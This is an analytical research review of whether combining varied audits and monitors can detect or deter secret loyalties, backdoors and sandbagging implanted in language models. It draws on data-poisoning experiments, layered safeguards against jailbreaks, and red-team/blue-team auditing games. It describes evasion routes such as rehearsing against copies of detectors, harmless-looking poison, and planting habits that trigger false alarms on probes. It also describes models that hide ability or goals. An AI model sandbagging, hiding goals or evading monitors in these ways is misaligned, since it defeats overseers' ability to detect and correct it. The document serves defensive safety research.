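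Unreliable training may also fail to deter the people who matter most. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* suggests that many implanters would accept a 90% risk of an AI takeover for a 10% chance of a superintelligence loyal to them.

### Tests that look at different things

The three unrelated detectors that He and colleagues combined all took the same picture as input, so one set of changes to it could evade all three. Tests for hidden loyalties can be more varied. A data audit examines documents, a probe measures activations, a monitor tracks what the model does in use, and an access log records what employees did. Making a document look harmless does not remove the login of the person who added it from the access log. An implanter has to solve several problems at once to get past all of these tests, and solving one may not help with the others.

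This is probably the best reason to expect a better result than in image classification, but it has two weaknesses. First, auditors have to examine the stages together. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that tampering spread over early and late training may look innocent at each stage, so separate auditors who don't share their findings could all approve their own part. Second, one insider may have access to several stages. The agenda cites an experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, with so little loss of robustness that ordinary testing could miss it. It therefore suggests that defenders may need monitors from an independent source.

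Little direct evidence shows whether varied tests work better together. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) expect a combination of audit methods to be harder to deceive than any single method, because auditors could exploit inconsistencies between the results, but they did not test this.

### When an imperfect ensemble is enough to deter

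An ensemble deters an implanter if it makes trying a bad bet. Let V be what the implanter gains if the loyalty works and nobody finds it, L what the implanter loses if the defenders find it and punish the attempt, and D the chance that they find it. The average value of an attempt is then

(1 − D) · V − D · L,

which is positive only if

D < V / (V + L).

Suppose an undetected implant is worth V = 100 to the implanter, and being caught means a loss of L = 200. An attempt is then worthwhile only if the ensemble's catch rate is below V/(V + L) = 100/300, or one third. If the ensemble catches 25% of implants, the expected value of an attempt is 75 − 50 = 25, and a rational implanter goes ahead. If another detector raises the catch rate to 40%, the expected value falls to 60 − 80 = −20, and the implanter doesn't try, even though 60% of implants would still get through.

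This argument answers the evidence from image classifiers. He et al. judged a combination a failure if attackers could still get past it without visible distortion, which is reasonable when a failed attempt carries no penalty. When there is a penalty, a detector that misses most implants can still be worth adding. Its value depends on where the threshold lies, since raising D from 5% to 20% would not deter the implanter above. But implanters differ in what they stand to gain and lose, so each improvement may deter a few more of them.

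The simple condition leaves out two things that affect the threshold. The implant may not work, and defenders who find it may not be able to punish anyone. Let q be the chance that an undetected implant works, and a the chance that the defenders punish the implanter once they have found the implant. The condition becomes

D < qV / (qV + aL).

| Situation | V | L | q | a | An attempt pays if D is below |
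|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 100 | 200 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| The implant works half the time | 100 | 200 | 0.5 | 1 | 20% |
| Punishment follows one discovery in four | 100 | 200 | 1 | 0.25 | 67% |
| A very large prize | 10,000 | 200 | 1 | 1 | 98% |
| A very large prize, but the implant works one time in ten | 10,000 | 200 | 0.1 | 1 | 83% |

With these invented numbers, an implant that works only half the time lowers the threshold for deterrence from 33% to 20%, so a weaker ensemble is enough. The implanter's alignment problem therefore matters even if it never exposes anyone. The example also shows where deterrence fails.

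Deterrence fails first when the implanter stands to gain an enormous amount. Forethought's main worry about data poisoning is that someone could use a loyal AI to seize power. Its *AI-enabled coups* identifies leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI. For someone who expects to end up running a country, the value of success, V, may be so large that only a nearly perfect ensemble would deter them, and even a 90% chance that the implant fails does not lower the threshold for deterrence much. The ensemble might still catch such a person, but the risk of being caught would not prevent the attempt.

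Deterrence also depends on knowing whom to punish. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that defenders have an advantage because they need to catch each principal only once. A researcher caught implanting a loyalty can lose their job, face prosecution and never work at a leading AI company again. The essay concedes that this works less well against states, which are hard to prosecute or permanently exclude from a network. Banerjee and Aarne expect a state to face diplomatic consequences and perhaps sanctions. They also say that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly covers tampering for a foreign government, but as far as they know, no court has decided whether the main US computer-crime statute covers employees who subvert a model using their authorized access.

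Implanters may also be able to pass off a deliberate loyalty as an accidental one. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was consulting Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. The company said this was unintended and happened because the model knew who had made it. If models commonly pick up such leanings on their own, a leaning toward the chief executive is weak evidence that the executive had it implanted. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* raises the possibility that a secret loyalty would not be incriminating enough to justify significant penalties. Its author considers a loyalty that seems designed for concealment more incriminating, and thinks an employee's excuse for it would probably be unconvincing.

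An implanter can also try again if defenders don't learn who made the implant, which removes much of the difference between an implanter and an image attacker. If defenders find 90% of implants and each attempt is independent, an implanter who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of getting at least one through.

Rehearsal weakens the deterrence argument most because it lowers D itself. An implanter with copies of the detectors can work on a practice model until it passes all of them, and only then tamper with the real one. If this brings D down to 1%, then with V at 100 the penalty would have to exceed 9,900 to deter the attempt. Deterrence works only if implanters believe that the tests are good, but the more defenders reveal to convince them, the easier it is to rehearse.

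### Four layers of defense

Banerjee and Aarne propose defense in depth, an approach from security engineering that layers different protections so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the rest. They recommend four layers: infrastructure security, data auditing, model auditing and AI control (monitoring and restricting models in use). These layers raise D in the deterrence condition, but they also affect its other terms. Good records make punishment more likely, and restrictions on the deployed model reduce what the implanter stands to gain.

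Infrastructure security is meant to stop tampering before it happens. Under the proposal, changing a dataset or releasing a model would require several people's approval. The developer would also log every change to the data and keep it in storage that nobody can overwrite. The checksums that protect a finished model are much less useful during training, because the weights change constantly and have no fixed version to compare against. Saving a complete record of each training step would probably need more storage than is available. Training runs also do not repeat exactly, so auditors may not be able to rule out tampering by rerunning one.

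The same layer includes keeping the data filters secret, partly by dividing the work so that no single team understands the whole system. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that this slows people down and concentrates power in the few who see all of it. That concentration is a serious drawback when some of the most likely implanters are senior staff.

Data auditing adds filters, records of where data came from, and methods for tracing a behavior to the training examples that produced it. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique that detects the newer kinds of harmless-looking poison, in which neither the trigger nor the intended behavior has to appear in the data. They are more hopeful about cases where the auditor already suspects a particular behavior, such as writing insecure code, and searches for the data responsible.

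They want developers to run behavioral and white-box tests on every saved version of a model, not just the last one. This would give auditors several chances to notice a loyalty and some idea of when it appeared, though thorough audits of very large models are expensive. They consider behavioral tests alone inadequate for national security and recommend combining white-box tests with audits of the training data.

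AI control assumes that the first three layers may have failed. The developer continues to distrust a model that has passed every audit, so it gives the model narrow tasks, isolates it from other systems, and monitors its actions and written reasoning. If the monitor catches something, the developer can withdraw the model. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, robust monitoring could restrict a secretly loyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions. An implanter hoping for a coup would then get only a slight bias, which makes the attempt less attractive even if nobody discovers the loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne call AI control the least developed of the four layers.

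They also suggest that governments buy models from several developers and have the models check one another's work. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* supports this, arguing that a principal who gets into one company is unlikely to get into all of them, so one company's loyal model would be checked by honest ones. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that a principal who has implanted one loyalty has probably put similar ones in other models too. The cross-checks also need several companies with comparable models, and the first essay says it is more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of the rest.

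Banerjee and Aarne argue that only a combination of layers can protect a model. They base this on the known gaps in each layer rather than on tests of the combination, and they describe all four layers as significantly underdeveloped. Their first recommendation to the US government is to organize exercises in which intelligence agencies attack the developers' infrastructure and private security companies try to poison frontier models.

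## What happens to the arithmetic when detectors miss the same models

The usual calculation for three detectors that each miss 30% of tampered models assumes that their misses are independent. It multiplies the miss rates, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so 2.7% of tampered models would get past all three.

The multiplication is right only if the detectors miss independently, meaning that a miss by one says nothing about whether another will miss the same model. In general, the chance that all three miss is

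P(1 misses) × P(2 misses, given that 1 missed) × P(3 misses, given that 1 and 2 missed).

The second and third factors are 30% only if the detectors' misses are independent. If the other detectors also miss every tampered model that the first one misses, both factors are 100%, and the ensemble misses 30% of tampered models, the same as one detector alone. The image detectors that let through up to 96% of the pictures made to fool another detector were close to that extreme. Sceptics and supporters of stacking disagree first about where an ensemble of audits would fall between independence and complete overlap.

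### Some implants are harder to catch than others

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make critical systems safer with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The method helps only if the programs rarely fail on the same input. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out what happens when some inputs are harder than others. For each input, they considered what share of all the programs programmers might write would fail on it.

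The model carries over to audits if implants take the place of inputs and detectors take the place of programs. Let t be the chance that a detector, picked at random from those auditors might build, misses a given implant. For that one implant the picks are independent, so n detectors all miss it with probability tⁿ. Over implants of varying difficulty, the chance is the average of that quantity,

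P(all n miss) = E[tⁿ],

where E means the average over the implants that auditors might face. Multiplying the miss rates gives (E[t])ⁿ instead, which takes the average first and the power afterwards. That figure is never larger than the true one and is usually smaller. With two detectors, the gap is exactly the variance of t:

E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t).

Suppose that half of all implants are harder to detect, with t = 0.5, and the other half are easier, with t = 0.1. The average miss rate is still 30%. All three detectors miss a harder implant with probability 0.5³ = 0.125 and an easier one with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. On average, all three miss 6.3% of implants, more than twice the 2.7% we get by multiplying the average miss rates (0.3³).

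The detectors' misses are dependent in this example because each miss is evidence that the implant is the kind that is harder to detect, even though the detectors do not influence one another. Before any test, the implant is equally likely to be of either kind. If the first detector misses it, the chance that it is the harder kind rises to 83%, and the second detector's chance of missing rises from 30% to 43%. After two misses, the third detector's chance of missing is 48%. Multiplying 0.30 × 0.43 × 0.48 gives the same 6.3%, apart from rounding.

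An adaptive implanter chooses an implant instead of drawing one at random. Picking the kind that is harder to detect is enough to get past three detectors 12.5% of the time.

| Number of detectors | Miss rate under independence | Implant drawn at random | Implanter picks the harder kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 9% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
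| 10 | 0.0006% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

With ten detectors, multiplying their individual miss rates understates the ensemble's miss rate for a random implant by a factor of more than 80. Eckhardt and Lee found errors on a similar scale in an invented example where a program failed on average twice in 10,000 runs. Bringing the system's failure rate below one in a billion would take five programs if they failed independently, but seventeen under their model. Their system failed when a majority of its programs did, so those numbers do not apply directly to the any-alarm rule.

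They also proved that independence requires t to be the same for every implant, except for a set that never comes up in practice. A low average miss rate therefore doesn't show that detectors are independent, since ten detectors that each miss 1% of implants may all miss the same 1%.

### Whether an implant exists that passes every test

In the table, even the adaptive implanter's chances fall quickly as detectors are added, but only because the hardest implant to detect has t = 0.5. With t = 0.95, ten detectors would still miss the implant 60% of the time, and with t = 1, adding detectors would not help. If one implant in a thousand has t = 1, an implanter can use it to evade every detector, but it barely changes the average over implants, which is what an ordinary evaluation estimates.

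The calculation also understates the tamperer's chances because it leaves out the tamperer's ability to test implants on copies of the detectors. If each attempt at an implant of the harder kind has an independent 12.5% chance of getting past all three detectors, ten attempts have a 74% chance of producing at least one that does.

An implant that does nothing would pass every honest test, so the implanter needs one that both passes and works. The ensemble succeeds against an adaptive implanter if every implant that passes it is too weak or unreliable to be worth having. Neither multiplied miss rates nor Eckhardt and Lee's correction can show whether this is so, because neither includes what the implanter gives up in order to pass. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on monitors that read a language model's activations,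 found that evasion that worked against one kind of monitor often worked against others, but that it reduced performance on a complex task.

### Programs that failed together

The best-known experimental test of independence, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), involved no attacker. In the experiment, 27 students wrote the same program from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

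Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 that their test statistic implies for independent failures. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

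Shared teaching did not explain the result, since the common faults Knight and Leveson analyzed all involved programs from both universities. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. These findings fit Eckhardt and Lee's account, in which people who work separately make mistakes in the same difficult places.

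The experiment also offers some support for stacking. On every test, at least 19 of the 27 programs were right, so a majority vote of all 27 would never have failed. Dependence made redundancy less useful than the multiplication implied, but not useless. Knight and Leveson suggested that a larger number of versions might still reach the required reliability, and warned that their result might not extend to other applications. Proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had described their work inaccurately.

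However, the test cases were random, whereas an implanter with copies of the detectors would search for a model that defeats as many of them as possible.

### Detectors with different blind spots

Eckhardt and Lee treated all programs as draws from one population, so an input that was hard for one was hard for the rest. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let teams use deliberately different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. If t_A and t_B are the chances that two kinds of detector miss a given implant, then

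P(both miss) = E[t_A] · E[t_B] + Cov(t_A, t_B).

The covariance is positive when the same implants are hard for both detectors. It is negative when implants that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the pair then does better than it would if the detectors' misses were independent.

For instance, suppose half of all implants come from data that looks harmless but produce conspicuous behavior, while the other half come from suspicious data but produce subtle behavior. A behavioral test misses 10% of the first kind and 50% of the second. A data audit misses 50% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Each detector misses 30% on average, but together they miss 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of either kind. They would miss 9% if their misses were independent across all implants, and 13% if they had the same blind spots. An adaptive implanter gains nothing by choosing between the two kinds. Against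 two detectors with the same blind spots, the implanter could choose the kind that each misses half the time and get through 25% of the time.

This is the mathematical argument for testing different things. Littlewood and Miller also derived the best way to allocate different methods in certain systems that, like the any-alarm rule, work as long as one component does. They found no comparably simple result for systems that need two of three components to work. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) later argued in *Redundancy and diversity in security* that basic insights from this reliability research apply to security, including intrusion detection.

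The example leaves out the possibility that the implanter finds a third kind of implant, with harmless-looking data and subtle behavior, that both detectors miss half the time. Using different detection methods helps against an adaptive implanter only to the extent that such implants are hard to build or not worth having.

### How often language-model detectors fail together

Recent measurements mostly concern language models that grade text, called judges, and safeguards that block harmful requests. They are indirectly relevant to hidden loyalties because auditors also use judges and probes.

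Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. The correct answer was whatever the majority of 100 human annotators had chosen. The judges erred on 28% to 36% of 1,000 items, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was φ = 0.391, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

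effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.391, no number of them can be equivalent to more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. This small gain is less of a problem for the any-alarm rule, which needs only one detector to be right. The best judge erred on 28% of the items, but all nine erred on only 5%. However, all nine were right on just 29% of the items, so a panel like this would raise many false alarms if each error on a clean model set one off.

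Using judges from different developers or of different types does not reliably remove the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 comparison of more than 350 models, found stronger correlation between models with the same developer or base architecture, but also between models that were individually more accurate, which its conclusion interprets as the errors themselves converging. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of automated judge. For detectors of deliberately flawed code, *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found no measurable gain from mixing model families, and smaller gains from combining detectors as the individual detectors improved. Averaging the scores suppresses errors specific to one judge but leaves those that all the judges share,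 according to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026).

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) came closest to measuring an ensemble of audits under attack, in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small language model from 2023, and measured how often attackers who knew the safeguards could get harmful answers to 100 requests. The safeguards included two probes and a guard model, a separate network that classifies requests and answers as harmful or acceptable.

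With no safeguard, the attacks succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model alone reduced this to 3%, while each of the other six safeguards alone left it between 65% and 75%. Multiplying those six rates predicts that attacks on all six together would succeed about 14% of the time, but they succeeded 57% of the time. Much of the gap arises because most of the six did almost nothing against these attacks, so the multiplication counts the unprotected model's own refusals six times.

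Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried a more careful prediction, counting only the requests on which all six safeguards had failed when attacked separately. This gave 47%, which was still too low. One likely reason is that attacks sometimes fail by chance. Each attack on the unprotected model succeeds on 74% of requests, but their figures imply that two separate attacks would both succeed on only about 67%. A prediction based on six separate attacks therefore attributes some of these chance failures to the safeguards.

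Stacking the six detectors did help somewhat, giving 57% compared with 65% for the strongest one alone (lower is better). None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member. Adding the six to the guard model changed its 3% to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The results partly support Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. Controlling for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71% of the association between the six weaker safeguards' failures, but only 34% on a second model that refused harmful requests more readily. In Kohli's experiment, difficulty accounted for less than 7% of the panel's shortfall, but Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about an item, which may be a poor guide to which items are hard for language models.

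Miss rates also changed with the attacker. The better probe blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none of the requests that attackers had adapted to it. The guard model's miss rate rose from 3% to 19% under a second kind of attack that used a thirtieth of the effort. It is therefore unsafe to use a miss rate measured against one attacker in a formula for another, even if the formula corrects for dependence. The percentages are unlikely to carry over to audits, because both target models are old and small and the attackers were changing requests rather than implanting a loyalty.

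### The price in false alarms

If three independent detectors under the any-alarm rule each flag 1% of clean models, the share that at least one of them flags is

1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%.

An auditor with 1,000 clean models would have to investigate about 30 of them instead of 10. Detectors that flag the same clean models add fewer false alarms. Alotaibi and Ahmed found such overlap among seven safeguards that wrongly turned away harmless requests. When the safeguards ran separately, 60 of 100 harmless requests were turned away by at least one of them, compared with 81 if their errors had been independent.

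The combined stack refused 83% of the requests, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Two of the safeguards changed how the model produced its answers, and the combination caused new refusals. Audits that only examine a finished model should not interact this way, so the 60% figure is probably a better guide to how their false alarms would combine.

Three independent detectors would each have to flag only about 0.33% of clean models to bring the combined rate back to 1%. Each would then miss more tampered models, and how many more depends on the scores. The table below assumes that a detector's scores follow a bell curve of the same width for clean models and for each kind of implant, and that the detectors miss any particular implant independently.

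| One detector's miss rate at 1% false alarms | Three detectors, 2.97% false alarms in total | Three detectors, 1% false alarms in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 27% |
| 90% | 73% | 86% |

For the mixture of easier and harder implants used earlier, the three detectors' combined miss rate rises from an average of 6.3% to about 14%. This is still less than half the 30% for one detector with the same number of false alarms, so stacking remains worthwhile against implants that each detector has a fair chance of catching. If an implant gets past a single detector 90% of the time, adding two more detectors lowers that rate only to 86%.

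## What audits of deliberately altered language models have found

Researchers can measure how well audits work by altering a model themselves and then auditing it. They call a model with a known, deliberate flaw a model organism. Experiments with such models show where behavioral tests, probes and data audits catch flaws that the others miss, but none of the experiments below ran all three against a tamperer who had prepared for all three.

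### Five behavioral tests and one data audit

Lamerton and Roger's implants most closely resemble a hidden loyalty. They altered the 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen-2.5, an open language model, so that each secretly favored one politician. If a user had extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. In conversations written to trigger the loyalty, all three sizes showed it about 70% of the time. They almost never showed the same behavior in favor of a different politician.

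The audit used five techniques with fixed prompts. The auditors asked direct questions, wrote the first words of the model's answer, wrote the first words of a supposedly private scratchpad, gave the model raw text without the usual chat format, and let it write the user's side of a conversation as well as its own. Each technique had ten prompts, and the auditors used each prompt three times, so each technique produced 30 answers per model at each of the five levels of auditor knowledge.

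No technique produced a revealing answer at the first three levels, although the auditors at level three knew what kind of user would activate the loyalty, but not whom it served. Counting four more 7-billion-parameter models with variations in their training data, the auditors collected 3,150 answers at these levels, and none revealed the loyalty. Combining the five tests under any rule would not have helped, because none of them detected anything.

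At level four, the auditors knew the politician but not the activation condition, and some answers did reveal the loyalty.

| Technique at level four | 1.5B model | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| First words of the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First words of a scratchpad | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Raw text | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Model writes both sides | 10% | 0% | 7% |

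These are shares of answers, not of models. An auditor who asks 30 times needs only one revealing answer to become suspicious, so even 10% could be enough. Even counted by model, stacking the techniques added nothing, because direct questions alone drew at least one revealing answer from six of the seven altered models and the other four techniques drew none from the seventh.

Real auditors would probably do worse at level four, because Lamerton and Roger knew what they were looking for. An answer counted only if it named the politician, the kind of user and the behavior. An automated judge flagged candidate answers, and inspection showed that about a third of them were false alarms. Models questioned this way often describe hidden objectives they don't have, and an auditor who doesn't know the true objective can't be sure which descriptions are false.

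Lamerton and Roger also ran Petri, the automated auditing agent, for 20 full conversations per model at each level. Petri's scores for altered and clean models were about the same until level five, where it was given both the politician and the activation condition. People who read the level-five transcripts saw the loyalty in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models.

Finding no revealing answers among one model's 150 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. If the true rate were 1%, an auditor who asked 300 questions would have a 95% chance of getting at least one revealing answer. Pooling all 3,150 answers lowers the upper limit to about 0.1%, assuming the models are alike. At that rate, an auditor would need about 3,000 questions for the same chance.

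The data audit did much better, despite relying on much less knowledge. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each training set and had a small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. The prompt did not mention loyalties or politicians. The top ratings below are for the three sets in which they had diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones.

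| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Of these, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The share of top-rated conversations that were poisoned fell from 71% to 33%, while the number of clean ones among them stayed at two. The drop seems to reflect fewer poisoned conversations in the samples rather than a decline in the monitor's ability to detect them. A sample of 100 should contain about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned conversations at the three poisoning rates, so the monitor gave its top rating to roughly a third to a half of them.

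This is the clearest case so far of one type of detector catching what another missed. Behavioral tests found nothing in the diluted models at the first three levels, while a data audit that cost almost nothing found poisoned conversations in all three training sets. The audit did not identify the altered models by itself, since a clean set might also produce two top ratings in 100. But someone has to read only three to seven conversations to find one in which an assistant urges a user toward political violence.

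The implanter in this experiment did not adapt to the data audit. The poisoned conversations showed the harmful behavior openly, and Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker might write data that evades monitoring entirely. The implanter barely adapted to the behavioral tests either. A narrow loyalty is designed not to show in most conversations, but nobody trained these models against the auditors' questions. The behavioral tests therefore failed against an attacker who had not studied them, which is more worrying for auditors than a failure against an adaptive attacker.

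The result is limited because Lamerton and Roger tried no probes, and they suggest that white-box methods might succeed where theirs failed. The loyalty also often failed to appear when Petri conducted the conversation. The three diluted models showed it in 55% to 65% of the conversations written to set it off, but in only three of 300 conversations with Petri, all at level five. Some implants may have passed the audit because they were fragile, and a fragile loyalty might also fail to serve its principal when real users talk to the model.

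### How much data an auditor has to read

If a share p of the training conversations is poisoned, a random sample of n contains at least one poisoned conversation with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 3.125% of conversations are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has a 96% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.96875¹⁰⁰). If only 0.025% are poisoned, or one in 4,000, the chance falls to 2.5%, and the auditor needs a sample of about 12,000 to have a 95% chance of including one.

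The monitor also has to detect the poisoned conversations. If it gives its top rating to one in three of them, as it roughly did at the lowest share tested, the auditor needs three times as many samples, about 36,000. On average, these contain nine poisoned conversations, three of which get the top rating. If 2% of clean conversations also get it, the auditor has to find those three among about 720 false alarms.

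Reading all 723 would be tedious but feasible, taking one person about 24 hours at two minutes each. Implanters can double the auditor's work by halving the poisoned share, but a loyalty needs much more poisoned data than a simple backdoor, so they cannot keep halving it without risking a failed implant. Dilution alone therefore seems unlikely to defeat a determined data audit. Harmless-looking poison is a bigger danger, because a monitor that never rates it highly will miss it however large the sample is.

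### How many loyalties an auditor has to try

Behavioral tests did work at level five, so an auditor who knows neither the principal nor the activation condition could try every plausible pair. With 50 principals, 40 conditions and 20 runs for each pair, that takes

50 × 40 × 20 = 40,000 runs.

For the longer list of suspects, with 25 high-priority candidates and at least 500 insiders, the total is at least 420,000. Lamerton and Roger say a brute-force search would take too much computation even for a moderately broad range of candidates. A large AI company could perhaps run 40,000 automated conversations, but the true condition would still have to be among the 40 it tested.

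A search this wide can also produce many false alarms, because each of the 2,000 pairs is a detector under the any-alarm rule. At a false alarm rate of 1% per pair, a clean model would set off about 20 alarms. The auditor therefore has to set a much stricter threshold, which could miss a loyalty that shows only weakly.

If clean models give a loyal-looking response in 5% of runs, and the auditor raises an alarm only when at least 7 of a pair's 20 runs look loyal, a clean model has about a 7% chance of setting off at least one alarm across all 2,000 pairs. The same threshold has a 75% chance of catching a loyalty that shows in 40% of runs on the right pair, the lowest rate Petri produced from the three main models at level five. It has only about a 5% chance of catching one that shows in 18% of runs.

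The 18% is the measured rate at which the fixed prompts exposed the 7-billion-parameter model when auditors named the right politician and condition. The rate was 4% to 8% when they substituted one of four other politicians. With enough runs, an auditor can use that comparison to confirm a suspicion about one politician. At level four, where the auditors had the politician but not the condition, Petri's scores for the right politician did not differ meaningfully from its scores for the four others. The assumed 5% also matters, because no threshold could separate a loyalty from noise as high as the smallest clean model's 70%.

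Narrowing the list of pairs would help more than running more tests. If a data audit turned up even one poisoned conversation, it would reveal the politician and probably the condition. The auditor could then skip the other 1,999 pairs and use the behavioral test to check whether the poison had changed the model's behavior. A simple any-alarm rule misses this benefit because it does not use the data audit's findings to direct the behavioral test.

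### A contest between implanters and auditors

A contest led by the UK AI Security Institute tested probes under harder conditions. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a "red team" of three or four people altered five models, and a "blue team" of about the same size audited them. Two of the models sandbagged, meaning that they hid some of their ability on tests, and performed fully only if the prompt contained a secret signal. The other three were benign. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that each benign model was. It also had to support its accusations with evidence that a referee found clear.

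The red team was fully adaptive toward behavioral tests, since the rules let it train its models against tests like those it expected. It could not train them against probes, but it could give them harmless habits that it thought would confuse probes. It gave such habits to benign models and to one of the sandbaggers.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and train probes for deception. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models on a few correct answers to see whether this revealed hidden ability. Its overall confidence that each model was sandbagging was as follows.

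| Model | Truth | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one kind of task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team correctly classified one of five models in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it said it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release.

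The red team had prepared thoroughly for the behavioral tests, and Cedar passed them by imitating a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked like honest ones. The probes still detected it. Their deception scores were clearly higher on Cedar than on a trusted reference model across many tasks.

The blue team made little use of this result because the probes had also produced false alarms. The planted habits triggered the probes on Baobab and Oak. Maple's scores also looked high, because the team had compared them with too few ordinary conversations. One probe gave nonsensical scores on Oak, and the team rightly discarded it after a validation test. The team couldn't tell which probe results to believe, so it relied mainly on prompting, which suggested the wrong conclusion.

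Automatically flagging any model that set off at least one detector would have caught both sandbaggers in the first phase, Oak through the behavioral tests and Cedar through the probes. It would also have flagged all three benign models, making the verdict useless. The varied detectors did have different blind spots, as supporters of stacking predict, but the red team focused on raising the false alarm rate, and ensembles are especially vulnerable to this. Calculations of how hard it is to evade every detector leave out this strategy, in which the implanter can succeed despite an alarm if the auditors have stopped trusting the detector.

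The second phase shows that an extra test can also make auditors doubt a correct verdict. Training on correct answers exposed Cedar and cleared Maple. But Oak sandbagged only on a type of computer security puzzle, and the blue team ran out of time to train it on those puzzles. Training on other tasks did not change Oak's score on the puzzles, so the team lowered its confidence that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%. When Taylor's group later trained Oak on the puzzles, its score rose by 35 percentage points.

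Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a task always restored its full performance on that task. This was the blue team's best detector, though it sometimes raised the scores of benign models by 10 points or more. Auditors probably cannot use it directly to find hidden loyalties, because it requires a correct answer to train on and nobody can say how enthusiastic a model should be about Norvik.

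The contest also allows a rough comparison between careless and careful implanters. In an earlier trial round, the red team made only a token effort. The blue team, with 40 hours and only behavioral methods, caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the three benign models. When the red team was careful, the blue team had 160 hours and more tools but reached only one correct verdict out of five. The comparison rests on ten models and one blue team, and Taylor and colleagues think the team overstated its confidence because of the scoring rules. Still, the comparison agrees with the results from image classifiers.

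Auditors had more success in an earlier contest. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model the hidden goal of exploiting errors in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Three of four auditing teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers who implanted the goal had adapted to only one kind of detector, direct questioning, by training the model to deny the goal when asked. Lamerton and Roger report that direct questions never worked under realistic conditions, but that sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into more readable components, could recover the goal.

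The reward-model contest also differed from the other in having no benign models built to attract suspicion, so an auditor risked little by following up every lead. Its three successes out of four therefore show that varied tools can identify a hidden goal in a model that has one, but not that auditors could pick that model out of a group of clean ones.

### Whether an extra tool helps an automated auditor

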